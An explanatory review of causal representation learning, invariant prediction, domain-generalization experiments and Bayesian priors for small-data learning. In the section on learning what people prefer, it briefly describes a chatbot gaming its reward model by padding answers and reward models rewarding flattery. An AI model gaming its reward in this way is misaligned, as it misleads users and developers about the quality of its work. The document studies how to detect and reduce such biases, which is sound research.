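# Learning causal structure and abstractions from small data as a route to interpretable AI

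## What is being proposed, and what do its terms mean?

Most current AI systems learn by fitting statistical patterns in very large collections of examples. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and cognitive science have proposed that a system should instead learn an explicit model of what causes what, expressed in a small number of meaningful variables, from only a few examples. They expect such a system to be easier to understand and to keep working in conditions that its training data did not cover.

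The proposal bundles four claims:

- Predictions that rest on causes survive a change of conditions better than predictions that rest on association.
- An abstract description, one with fewer variables, takes less data to learn.
- People can read a model whose structure is explicit, and can therefore check it.
- Causal structure, abstraction and readability support one another, so that work on one tends to bring the others along.

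A model can easily have some of the properties behind these claims without the others. "If the picture is mostly green, it shows a cow" is a short, readable rule that a learner could get from a dozen photographs, but it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. A simulation of every molecule in a falling vase would be causal throughout but too detailed for anyone to read.

### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

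Standard training takes a dataset of n inputs x with correct answers y, chooses a measure of error ℓ, and adjusts the model f to make the average error on the dataset, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), as low as possible. The model can rely on any feature of the input that lowers this average. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will fail on a cow on a sandy beach.

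The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a feature and the target that holds in the training data but can vanish or reverse when conditions change. A spurious link can still be real. Cows do stand on grass, and the background is useful evidence as long as the pictures come from similar places.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the same problem in real photographs. A commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. The paper also reports that a classifier trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the camera sites used in training and 41% of pictures from other sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures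 to the animal cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the scenery around the animal cannot account for the whole gap.

Routine testing does not expose the problem because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, and the shortcut works equally well on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to rely on position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when the shapes moved. The paper also argues that larger datasets would not remove such shortcuts, since a large dataset still reflects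 the regularities of its sources.

Six years of larger models have reduced the problem but not ended it. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared photographs of objects beside things they usually appear with and photographs of objects beside things they rarely appear with. Models from five current families scored between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points lower on the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. Photographs of unusual combinations may also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so it is useful to compare these results with a cut-and-paste experiment. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that fitted them less and less well. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models they tried, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched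 backgrounds to the worst.

The same experiment shows that these models recognise a cow mainly from the animal itself, with some help from the pasture. Accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 percentage points when the object appeared alone on a neutral background. When the object was removed, six representative models still named the right class from the background 13% of the time, far above chance among a thousand classes.

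Systems that answer questions about pictures also have this weakness, though how badly is harder to judge. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 such models, none later than mid-2025, on 124 questions where a misleading feature points to a wrong answer (an umbrella on a sunny day, say). Every model did worse than random guessing, but this was partly because the questions were collected from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o. More interestingly, further training on synthetic pictures with misleading features raised one small model's score from about 35% to 78% on types of misleading feature absent from that training, though its performance elsewhere fell somewhat. The training used no explicit causal model, so well-chosen data is a serious alternative to the proposal.

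### Seeing, doing and imagining

The alternative that the proposal has in mind is usually a structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define it as a set of variables, each with an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out, and fᵢ is a fixed function. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no chain of causes leads back to its own start. The rule that produces one variable from its direct causes is that variable's mechanism.

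Schölkopf and colleagues use heart failure as an example. A version of it with three variables and invented numbers shows how the parts work. A is a patient's age, E is whether the patient exercises, and H is whether the patient suffers heart failure.

- A: half the patients are old and half are young.
- E: 20% of the old exercise, and 80% of the young.
- H: each patient has a number U, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and suffers heart failure if U falls below a risk that depends on A and E. The risk is 0.40 for the old who do not exercise, 0.20 for the old who do, 0.10 for the young who do not and 0.05 for the young who do.

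One question, about seeing, is how often people who exercise have heart failure. Four in five of them are young, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 8%. The rate among people who do not exercise is 34%, so exercise appears to cut the risk by about three quarters.

A doctor advising patients needs to know how exercising would change their risk of heart failure. An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. If every patient is made to exercise, E no longer depends on age, half of those exercising are old, and 12.5% have heart failure. If nobody exercises, 25% have heart failure. Exercise therefore halves the rate, and the rest of the apparent benefit arises because people who choose to exercise tend to be younger. In the usual notation, P(H | E) is the probability of heart failure given the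 exercise observed, and P(H | do(E)) is the probability when exercise is set by intervention.

A third kind of question, called a counterfactual, is about what would have happened in an observed case if one variable had been different. For example, suppose an old patient did not exercise and had heart failure. Would exercise have prevented it? The heart failure shows that the patient's U was below 0.40. With exercise, the patient would have had heart failure only if U was below 0.20, which is half of that range. So there is a 50% chance that exercise would have prevented it. This patient's risk with exercise would also have been 50%, compared with 20% for an old patient who takes up exercise and about whom nothing else is known.

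Counterfactual answers depend on more than data. Suppose each patient had two independent numbers, one that applies with exercise and one that applies without it. All the percentages for seeing and doing would stay the same, but the illness would carry no information about what exercise would have done, and the answer would drop from 50% to 20%. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that many different assignments can produce the same probabilities.

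More records of the same kind do not show what an intervention would do. If the hospital never recorded its patients' ages, a million more files would make the estimates of 8% and 34% more precise but would not yield the 12.5% and the 25%. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) list this first among their reasons for taking causality seriously, arguing that scale alone cannot overcome a hidden common cause. A learner needs either background knowledge about which causal explanations are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experiments. For example, someone who wonders whether a switch controls a lamp can flip it at a time they choose. If the lamp responds, it is very unlikely that a timer or another person caused the change. A learner limited to association can also miss an effect that exists. In *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, Liu, Wei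 and colleagues (2022) imagine a learner that notices a daily gym-goer is weaker than a professional athlete and concludes that the gym does not always build strength.

The heart model also illustrates the claim about changed conditions. Suppose a second hospital prescribes exercise to its older patients, so that 80% of the old and 20% of the young exercise there. Only the mechanism of E has changed, and the four risks in the mechanism of H remain the same. Yet the patients who exercise now have heart failure slightly more often than the rest, 17% against 16%, so a predictor that had learned at the first hospital to treat exercise as a sign of low risk would predict poorly at the second. Researchers call each such set of conditions an environment, and methods for invariant prediction search for relations that stay the same across environments.

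In this example, ordinary training would have found the same four risks if the records had included age, so the causal model is useful here because it shows that age must be in the data. The risks carry over to the second hospital only if it differs in nothing else that affects the heart. Schölkopf and colleagues propose a more general principle, that the mechanisms of a system do not influence or inform one another. They also hypothesize that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms at once. A learner that stores each mechanism separately should then need few examples in a new setting, because it has to relearn only the altered ones. This reasoning is sound if the hypothesis holds, and how often it holds is an empirical question.

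### Fewer variables

An abstraction is a description with fewer variables that keeps what matters for a given set of questions. Lange and Kording contrast two explanations of why a vase broke. One is that kinetic energy turned into local stress, and cracks spread through countless molecules. The other is that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Similarly, they say that anyone can follow two marbles colliding, but when a whole bag spills across the floor, people think about the pile's volume and average speed instead of tracking each marble. The right level of abstraction depends on the purpose. A plan for lunch, for example, includes the restaurant and the route but not the muscle movements in each step.

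Summarizing several causes in one variable can reduce the data needed to learn their effects. A table of heart-failure risks for ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, and a learner needs enough patients to estimate each one. If the ten causes act only through a patient's general fitness, graded in three levels, the table needs only three entries. But the learner must either know the grading in advance or use data to discover it. And if one of the ten causes is a drug that damages the heart without affecting fitness, the three-entry table will wrongly predict what happens when doctors withdraw the drug. The formal definition of causal abstraction guards against this kind of error by requiring interventions on the detailed and simple models to give matching results.

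### Few examples of what?

"Small data" in this literature means few examples of the task at hand, not few examples in a system's whole history. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared human and machine learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. A person can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from a single example, then draw new versions of it and split it into strokes, while the standard dataset for training machines to read digits supplies 6,000 examples of each digit. Many later writers have repeated this comparison.

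The paper's other case was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The Deep Q-Network, a game-playing system from 2015, trained on it for the equivalent of 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 96% of the professional's score but still needed far more play. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert on video for two minutes, then roughly matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

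A reviewer objected that the contest was unfair, since the human players had years of experience with other games and the physical world, while the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues accepted this description and replied that it was their point, because people never start from scratch and the research problem is to find out what form their prior knowledge takes. In this field, a prior is whatever a learner assumes or prefers before it sees the data. This matters for the second of the four claims. A large language model that picks up a new task from three examples in its instructions is also learning from small data in this sense, even though it was trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime. So success with few examples does not by itself show that a system has an abstract or a causal model.

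### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

"Interpretability" can mean that a model is readable by design or that people explain it afterwards. A model is readable by design if the description people inspect is the same one that produces the predictions. In the heart model, for example, anyone can see how much the risk depends on exercise, and a cardiologist who thinks the figure for young patients is wrong can change it. Explaining a model afterwards means taking a system whose internal workings were not designed to be read, typically a neural network, and trying to work out what its predictions depend on.

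An explanation of that second kind can be wrong about the system it explains. One common technique highlights the parts of a picture to which a network gives the most weight, or "attention". *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports that information leaks between a network's representations of different parts of the same object. So when the technique highlights a bird's wing, the network may be using information from the bird's beak.

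Readability by design avoids this failure, but it requires variables that mean something to the reader and are few enough to follow. The claim about readability therefore depends heavily on abstraction. A readable model can still be wrong, as the green-means-cow rule shows, but a person can notice the mistake before the model misclassifies a cow on a beach.

### Where the proposal came from

The formal language comes mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work brought together causal graphs, the do-notation and rules for deciding when observational data alone can answer a question about an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues trace an older part of the idea, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay fixed, to the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

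Lake and colleagues made the psychological argument. They contrasted learning as pattern recognition, which puts prediction first, with learning as building models that explain what happened and let a person imagine events that did not happen. The ingredients they proposed included causal models, an infant's grasp of physical objects and other people's goals, and the ability to recombine known parts. They wanted to keep neural networks and expected future ones to acquire some of these abilities.

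Schölkopf and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2021. Work on causality had mostly started from variables chosen by human experts, such as age or blood pressure. Modern machine learning starts from raw data such as pixels, and individual pixels don't cause the outcomes a doctor cares about. They proposed inferring the causal variables from raw data, which they called causal representation learning. In a table comparing kinds of model, they list structural causal models as able to answer all three kinds of question, about seeing, doing and imagining. They put question marks against whether these models give physical insight and whether a machine can learn them from data.

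Lange and Kording use people as their working example, arguing that humans get by with rough causal models assembled on the spot. Someone who has never seen a balloon land on a porcupine can predict that it will pop, because quills are like needles. Lange and Kording think structural causal models capture this badly, since the formalism has no natural way to apply knowledge about cups to bowls. They want researchers to worry less about proving that a method finds the one true model and more about finding models good enough to act on. They also hope that human-like causal models will be easier to interpret, but give little argument for it. By their own account, people are so fond of causal stories that they will accept false ones to have something workable, which is a reason for caution.

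## Why would causal structure help when conditions change, and has it done so in tests?

A three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates most of the case for relying on causes and much of the case against it. X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. For instance, Y could be the severity of an illness, X₁ exposure to its cause, and X₂ a symptom.

- X₁ varies around zero with variance s.
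- Y := X₁ + noise of variance s.
- X₂ := Y + noise of variance 1.

Both X₁ and X₂ are clues to Y. The cause misses Y by noise of variance s and the symptom misses it by noise of variance 1. The best predictor weights each clue in inverse proportion to its noise:

Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(s + 1) + X₂ · s/(s + 1).

When s is 10, the full predictor puts a weight of 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the symptom, and its error variance is s/(s + 1), or about 0.9. A predictor that uses only the cause, Ŷ = X₁, has an error variance of 10. As long as conditions stay the same, the full predictor's error variance is eleven times smaller, and ordinary training will produce that predictor.

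But the best weights depend on s. When s is 1, they are 0.5 and 0.5. If the predictor uses only the cause, the best weight is 1 in every environment. Now suppose the symptom reverses, so that X₂ := −Y + noise, perhaps because a new treatment suppresses the symptom most strongly in the sickest patients. The full predictor's error variance rises to about 70, much worse than the 20 a doctor would get by guessing the average for every patient. The cause-only predictor's error variance stays at 10 because it doesn't use the symptom.

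Causal predictors therefore give up accuracy in exchange for stability. Whether this is a good exchange depends on which mechanism changes and by how much. The same arithmetic gives the error variances for some other changes, with both predictors fitted at s = 10:

| What changes after training | Full predictor | Cause-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 10 |
| The variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 100 | 0.9 | 10 |
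| The symptom weakens: X₂ := 0.8Y + noise | 1.9 | 10 |
| The symptom no longer depends on the illness | 19 | 10 |
| The symptom reverses: X₂ := −Y + noise | 70 | 10 |
| The cause works in reverse: Y := −X₁ + noise | 1.2 | 50 |

The cause-only predictor performs better only after the link between illness and symptom has lost about 70% of its strength. If the way the cause produces the illness changes instead, the cause-only predictor fails, because the symptom still tracks the illness and the cause no longer does.

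Arjovsky and colleagues claim a worst-case guarantee for the cause-only predictor, Ŷ = X₁. If the mechanisms of X₁ and X₂ can change in any way, while Y's mechanism keeps its form and its noise stays within a fixed limit, this is the only linear predictor whose error stays bounded. For example, if someone set X₂ to a million, any predictor that gave it weight would be wildly wrong. The guarantee is of little use to someone who expects only mild changes.

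### Finding stable relations without knowing the causes

In the example, the arrows are given, but a learner usually doesn't have them. It can still check whether a relation is the same in different environments if someone has kept the data from each environment separate. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that the pasture is incidental. Most developers pool and shuffle their photographs before training, which removes this evidence.

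An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, applies this idea to every subset of the features. For each subset, a researcher fits a separate regression in each environment and compares the errors. If the errors have the same distribution everywhere, the subset is a candidate for the set of causes. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so the computation quickly becomes impractical. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the method handles only linear relations and needs variables that could sensibly appear in a causal graph, which rules out pixels. It also fails on the illness example if s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The errors of the cause-only predictor then have different variances, so the method rejects the correct set of causes.

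Ordinary training on the pooled data from those two environments does no better, since it gives the symptom a weight of 0.94. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to ordinary training with some environments counted more heavily than others.

Their own method, invariant risk minimization, splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a final step w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

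minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible final step for Φ in every training environment.

The method needs both the sum, which makes the predictor accurate, and the condition, which makes it invariant. With the condition alone, it could produce a predictor that always answers zero, which is perfectly invariant but useless.

Solving this directly is hard, because each candidate Φ calls for a separate optimization in every environment. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and replaces the condition with a penalty:

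minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would lower the error in that environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal for that environment, and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy. For linear predictors, fixing w doesn't rule out any predictors, since Φ can include any rescaling.

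In the illness example with s at 10 and 20, the full predictor fitted in the first environment has a slope of zero there but about −1.65 in the other, so the method penalizes it. Among linear predictors, only the cause-only predictor and the one that always predicts zero avoid the penalty in both environments. The cause-only predictor has the lower error, so the method selects it when λ is large enough.

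However, the environments must differ in the right way. Suppose only the spread of X₁ varies between them and the noise in Y stays at 10. The weights 0.09 and 0.91 are then best in both environments, so the penalty is zero and the method keeps the symptom. The data contain no sign that the symptom might reverse elsewhere. A relation that holds across the training environments is evidence about new ones only if the mechanisms that will change later already changed during training. This condition is hard to meet, and impossible to meet with a single training environment.

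### Tests on pictures and tables

Early follow-up work, summarized in Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), was discouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, identified major failure cases, and other researchers responded with modified versions. One of these, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, treats the problem as a game among the environments and reports similar or better accuracy with much less variation between runs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop the original method, then compared it with other methods for coping with new conditions. It found that none of the methods consistently beat ordinary training across a range of image datasets.

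A poor result for an algorithm might only mean it is bad at finding causes. Nastl and Hardt therefore picked the causes from each task's features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. Their 16 prediction tasks used tables of data about people, on subjects such as health, employment, education and voting. The records in these tables fall into natural groups, or domains. They trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

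The diabetes table has 25 features, and its domains are racial groups. Four features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some, such as obesity and diet, that affect diabetes but that people also change after a diagnosis. Six features were effects of the illness, such as high blood pressure and strokes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the training domains and in the new ones. Models that used the wider, arguably causal set also did better than those that used the strict one. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. In the eight tasks with enough training domains for invariant risk minimization and related methods, these methods typically performed about as well as ordinary models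 restricted to causal or arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that did no better than the hand-picked ones.

Unsurprisingly, the causal models were less accurate overall. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, only five of 7,491 features counted as causal, and the illness example shows how much accuracy a predictor can lose by ignoring effects. The more damaging finding is that the drop in accuracy between old and new domains was no smaller for the causal models than for the others, even though greater stability was supposed to make up for their lower accuracy. A relation that stays exactly the same can still give worse predictions in a domain with more hard cases, so the drop isn't a pure test of invariance, but it does measure what a user of the model would care about.

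Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the test did not meet the theory's conditions. They took the three datasets with the largest performance gaps between causal and all-feature models and measured how much each feature's relation to the target shifted between domains. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the relations that shifted most, while the relations of many non-causal features hardly shifted. They argue that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured common causes were distorting the relations. A model that uses every feature will naturally do better if the features it adds are the ones with stable relations to the target.

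They also ran a simulation in which the non-causal features reverse their relation to the target, and the causal predictor performs better. This adds little evidence, because they wrote the reversal into the data. Their equation also generates the target from the supposedly non-causal features, so it is an odd model of a spurious correlation. Simulations often favour causal methods in this way. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an algorithm that removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap caused by misleading features in a pole-balancing game, but they describe it as ignoring such features by construction.

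The point about shifting features is good and explains the result, but it does less to defend the method. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, so the two sides largely agree on the facts. If careful people who consult the literature still choose "causes" whose relation to the target shifts, then picking causal features is not a practical way to get stability in data of this kind. Nastl and Hardt think it is now up to proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods win. A theorem also shows that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, but it does not show that a causal method will make a system robust.

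### A shortlist and a few new cases

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, accept that invariant methods frequently lose to ordinary training on realistic benchmarks, and give two reasons. First, the available environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant. Second, even when they do, those features may be weak predictors of the target where the model will be used. Invariant methods offer a guarantee about worst-case performance, whereas a hospital, for example, only needs a model that works well for its own patients.

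They therefore study a more modest use of causal knowledge, in which a learner has plenty of data from the old conditions and a few labelled cases from the new ones. Their example is skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease work the same way in both, but one symptom is known to look different on different skin, and another may or may not. So the learner trains two predictors on the old data, one using only the causes as features and one also using the second symptom, and chooses between them using the labelled cases from the new population.

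The number of new patients needed depends on Δ, the difference between the candidates' errors under the new conditions. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful procedure succeeds with a number of cases proportional to log(number of candidates)/Δ, provided that the old data are plentiful and the features have not moved too far from their old range. Plain cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does best on held-out cases, may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². In favourable conditions, a learner with a good shortlist needs only about d labelled cases to come within ε of the best possible error, where d is the number of features, however small ε is. A learner without causal knowledge needs about d/ε.

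They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about 1/Δ new cases, none can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited data from the old conditions. Since large changes in mechanisms produce large margins, causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot, which fits the table of errors above.

This claim is more believable than the original because the shortlist may contain wrong entries, which the new data will expose. It also connects the stability argument to small data, but differently from the idea of relearning only the mechanism that changed. However, the proofs cover only linear models with named features, and somebody still has to supply the shortlist.

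### Learning what people prefer

Chatbot developers face a severe version of the same problem. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

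Suppose people tended to prefer longer responses because these contained more detail. The reward model may then give credit for length itself, so the chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers. Training the chatbot on this score can therefore weaken the link between length and quality. A causal predictor's benefits ought to outweigh its drawbacks when changes are large and targeted like this, so reward models are a better place to look for those benefits than census tables.

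Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, first measured how correlated features affect a standard reward model. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences with a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores, which was 0.63 in the original dataset, across training sets of 15,000 comparisons. When the scores were uncorrelated, the model was right on 64.5% of test pairs in which the two scores favored different responses. At a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a routine test would have shown little of the damage.

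Both features affect the preference here, but informative examples are scarce. If the more truthful response also follows instructions better, any weighting of the two features gives the same verdict. Only pairs in which the features favor different responses show which matters more. If the differences in scores follow a bell curve, the features conflict in half of all pairs when their correlation is zero, but in only about 14% when it is 0.9.

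Their other experiment is about who writes the prompts. People who are checking whether a chatbot is helpful tend to write ordinary requests, and people who are checking whether it is harmless tend to write provocations. A reward model trained on their choices may confuse the labeller's aim with the type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three designs:

- The base model receives the text and the labeller's aim together.
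- The "multihead" model first builds a representation of the text without using the aim, then has a separate final step for each aim.
- The "adversarial" model adds a second network that tries to guess the aim from the representation, and training penalizes representations that make the guess easy.

They tested the models on pairs in which the prompt did not match the aim, using labels that another team had generated artificially. Accuracy depended on how often the two had matched in training:

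| Prompts matching the labeller's aim in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that both causal designs improve robustness, but their results support this only for the adversarial one. The multihead model already had a 2.9-point advantage when there was no misleading link, and that advantage shrank as the link grew stronger, so the model seems to be better in general rather than protected against confounding. The adversarial penalty added 0.8 points when there was no link and about 2.7 when 80% or 90% of prompts matched. When every prompt matched, both causal designs did slightly worse than the base model because no training example separated the aim from the prompt.

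Better data helped more than the adversarial design. Reducing the share of matching prompts from 90% to 50% raised the base model's score by 4.1 points, while the adversarial design scored 3.0 points above the base model at 90%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect preferences, for example by showing people two responses that differ in one chosen feature, or by asking them for their reasons.

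If developers know which feature is misleading, they can try to remove it. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train one network to compress each text into two groups of numbers and a second network to reconstruct the text from them. They penalize statistical dependence between one group and a label that marks the unwanted feature, such as flattery. The reward model then uses only that group. They prove that with enough data, and if the label influences the text strongly enough, this group will hold exactly the information unrelated to the label.

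"Unrelated" is a strict standard because anything correlated with the label counts as bias. If longer answers contain more useful detail, the method will tend to discard that detail along with the length.

Ng and colleagues tested the method on two biases that they planted themselves. In a set of questions where the user suggests an answer, they placed the phrase "Yes, you are right" so that it usually went with the better response during training, and then weakened this link in the tests. In a set of shoe reviews, the positive training examples were about colour and the negative ones about size, and the tests went as far as reversing this. They compared the method with an ordinary reward model built on the same text encoder, with an earlier method that adds a penalty for invariance, and with random scores. The figures are each model's accuracy on its worst test set:

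| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier invariance method | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Worst-case accuracy rose from 31% with the ordinary model to 60%, but a further test on the shoe reviews suggests that most of this gain came from the compression step rather than from removing the bias. A reward model trained on both groups of numbers still reached 55% in the worst case, and one trained on the biased group alone reached 53%. Discarding the biased group did reduce a separate measure of how much the model relied on colour and size, from 0.42 to 0.15. An accuracy of about 60% is not high for a choice between two options, and the networks tested (BERT and GPT-2) were small and old by current standards.

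The method needs a label for the bias, and developers may not know what to label. For this case, Ng and colleagues prove a second result that relies on having many labellers. If each labeller is swayed by different irrelevant features, the features that all of them respond to are the relevant ones. Their experiments do not test this version, and it fails when labellers share a bias. If every labeller slightly prefers long answers, for example, it will treat length as something people value.

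In robotics, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of asking people for their reasons. Suppose an annotator always prefers the robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. No number of these choices can show whether size or colour matters, but the sentence "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does. A choice alone carries at most one bit of information, so adding a reason also lets each annotation convey more.

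Hwang and colleagues convert the stated reason into a vector with a language model whose weights stay fixed. They split the representation of each robot movement into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the part along the vector to account for the preference. In the strict version of the method, the perpendicular part must contribute equally to both movements' scores. In the looser version, its contributions may differ, but by less than those of the part along the vector.

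Hwang and colleagues trained the reward model on simulated scenes in which size and colour always went together, then tested it with the pairings swapped. In a second set of tasks, they checked whether reasons learned on some tasks carried over to a new one. One baseline learned from the choices alone. The other also received the reasons, but used them only as an extra target to predict. The comparison with this second baseline is more informative because any advantage over it must come from how the method uses the reasons. In the best cases, they report 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy after the change in conditions, and twice the baselines' performance when they used the learned rewards to train a robot's behaviour on new tasks.

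Here the annotator supplies the causal knowledge and the learner applies it. This avoids the problem that made feature-picking fail in Nastl and Hardt's tables, because annotators are in a better position to know why they preferred one box to another than researchers are to know what causes diabetes. But annotators can still be wrong about their own reasons. If an annotator prefers a box because it is red, but says "large" because that sounds more sensible, the robot would learn to choose boxes by size.

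## How can a system learn from a few examples?

When examples are few, many patterns fit them by accident. Suppose a learner has 1,000 yes/no features that are unrelated to the right answer and vary like coin flips. Each feature has a 1/2ⁿ chance of matching the answer on all n examples. With 8 examples, about four features will match perfectly (1,000/256). With 20 examples, the expected number falls to about 0.001. If the data also include one feature that determines the answer, a learner with 8 examples will find about five features that match perfectly and can't tell from the data which is the right one.

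Unlike the link between cows and grass, these coincidences disappear with more data of the same kind, and a dozen more examples remove nearly all of them. A learner that can't get those examples needs a strong prior that favours some explanations over others from the start.

### What a prior does

Suppose someone has a rule in mind for picking numbers from 1 to 100 and gives four examples: 2, 8, 16 and 64. Most people will guess powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits. Bayes' rule accounts for the preference:

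P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule).

Suppose a system sees four powers of two, picked at random from the numbers up to 100 that satisfy an unknown rule. Four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two, so the examples favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" as the rule. Each pick has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two", since there are six powers of two up to 100, leaving out 1. The four examples together are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two".

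A learner that starts out considering even numbers ten times as plausible as powers of two would still prefer even numbers after seeing only the 16, by 10 to 8.3. After all four examples, it would favour powers of two by about 480 to 1.

The rule "the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64 and no others" fits the examples even better than "powers of two", by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Only the prior makes it the less probable rule. There are nearly four million ways to choose four numbers from a hundred, and a sensible prior gives each of them a tiny probability.

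The figure of 4,800 also depends on how the examples were chosen. If a teacher had drawn numbers at random from the whole range and said whether each one fitted the rule, both rules would have predicted a yes for all four examples, so the examples would not have favored either rule.

### How many examples are enough?

A standard result in learning theory shows how much data a narrower set of candidate rules saves. Let H be the set of rules that the learner considers, and suppose it picks any rule that fits all n examples. A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, survives n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the learner needs

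n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner has at least a 95% chance of learning a rule that is right in at least 90% of new cases. If 20 yes/no choices specify a rule, H has 2²⁰ members, about a million, and the learner needs about 169 examples. With 200 choices, the learner needs about 1,416.

The number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. The computing time may grow with the number of rules itself, because the learner still has to find one that fits. Going from 20 choices to 200 multiplies the examples needed by about eight and the candidate rules by about 10⁵⁴.

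Another version of the formula replaces |H| with 1/P(h), where P(h) is the prior probability of the rule the learner chooses. A rule that was plausible from the start needs fewer examples. Many methods for small data therefore use program induction, which searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so designers supply much of the prior knowledge when they choose that language. For example, "powers of two" is short in a language with multiplication and long in one with only addition.

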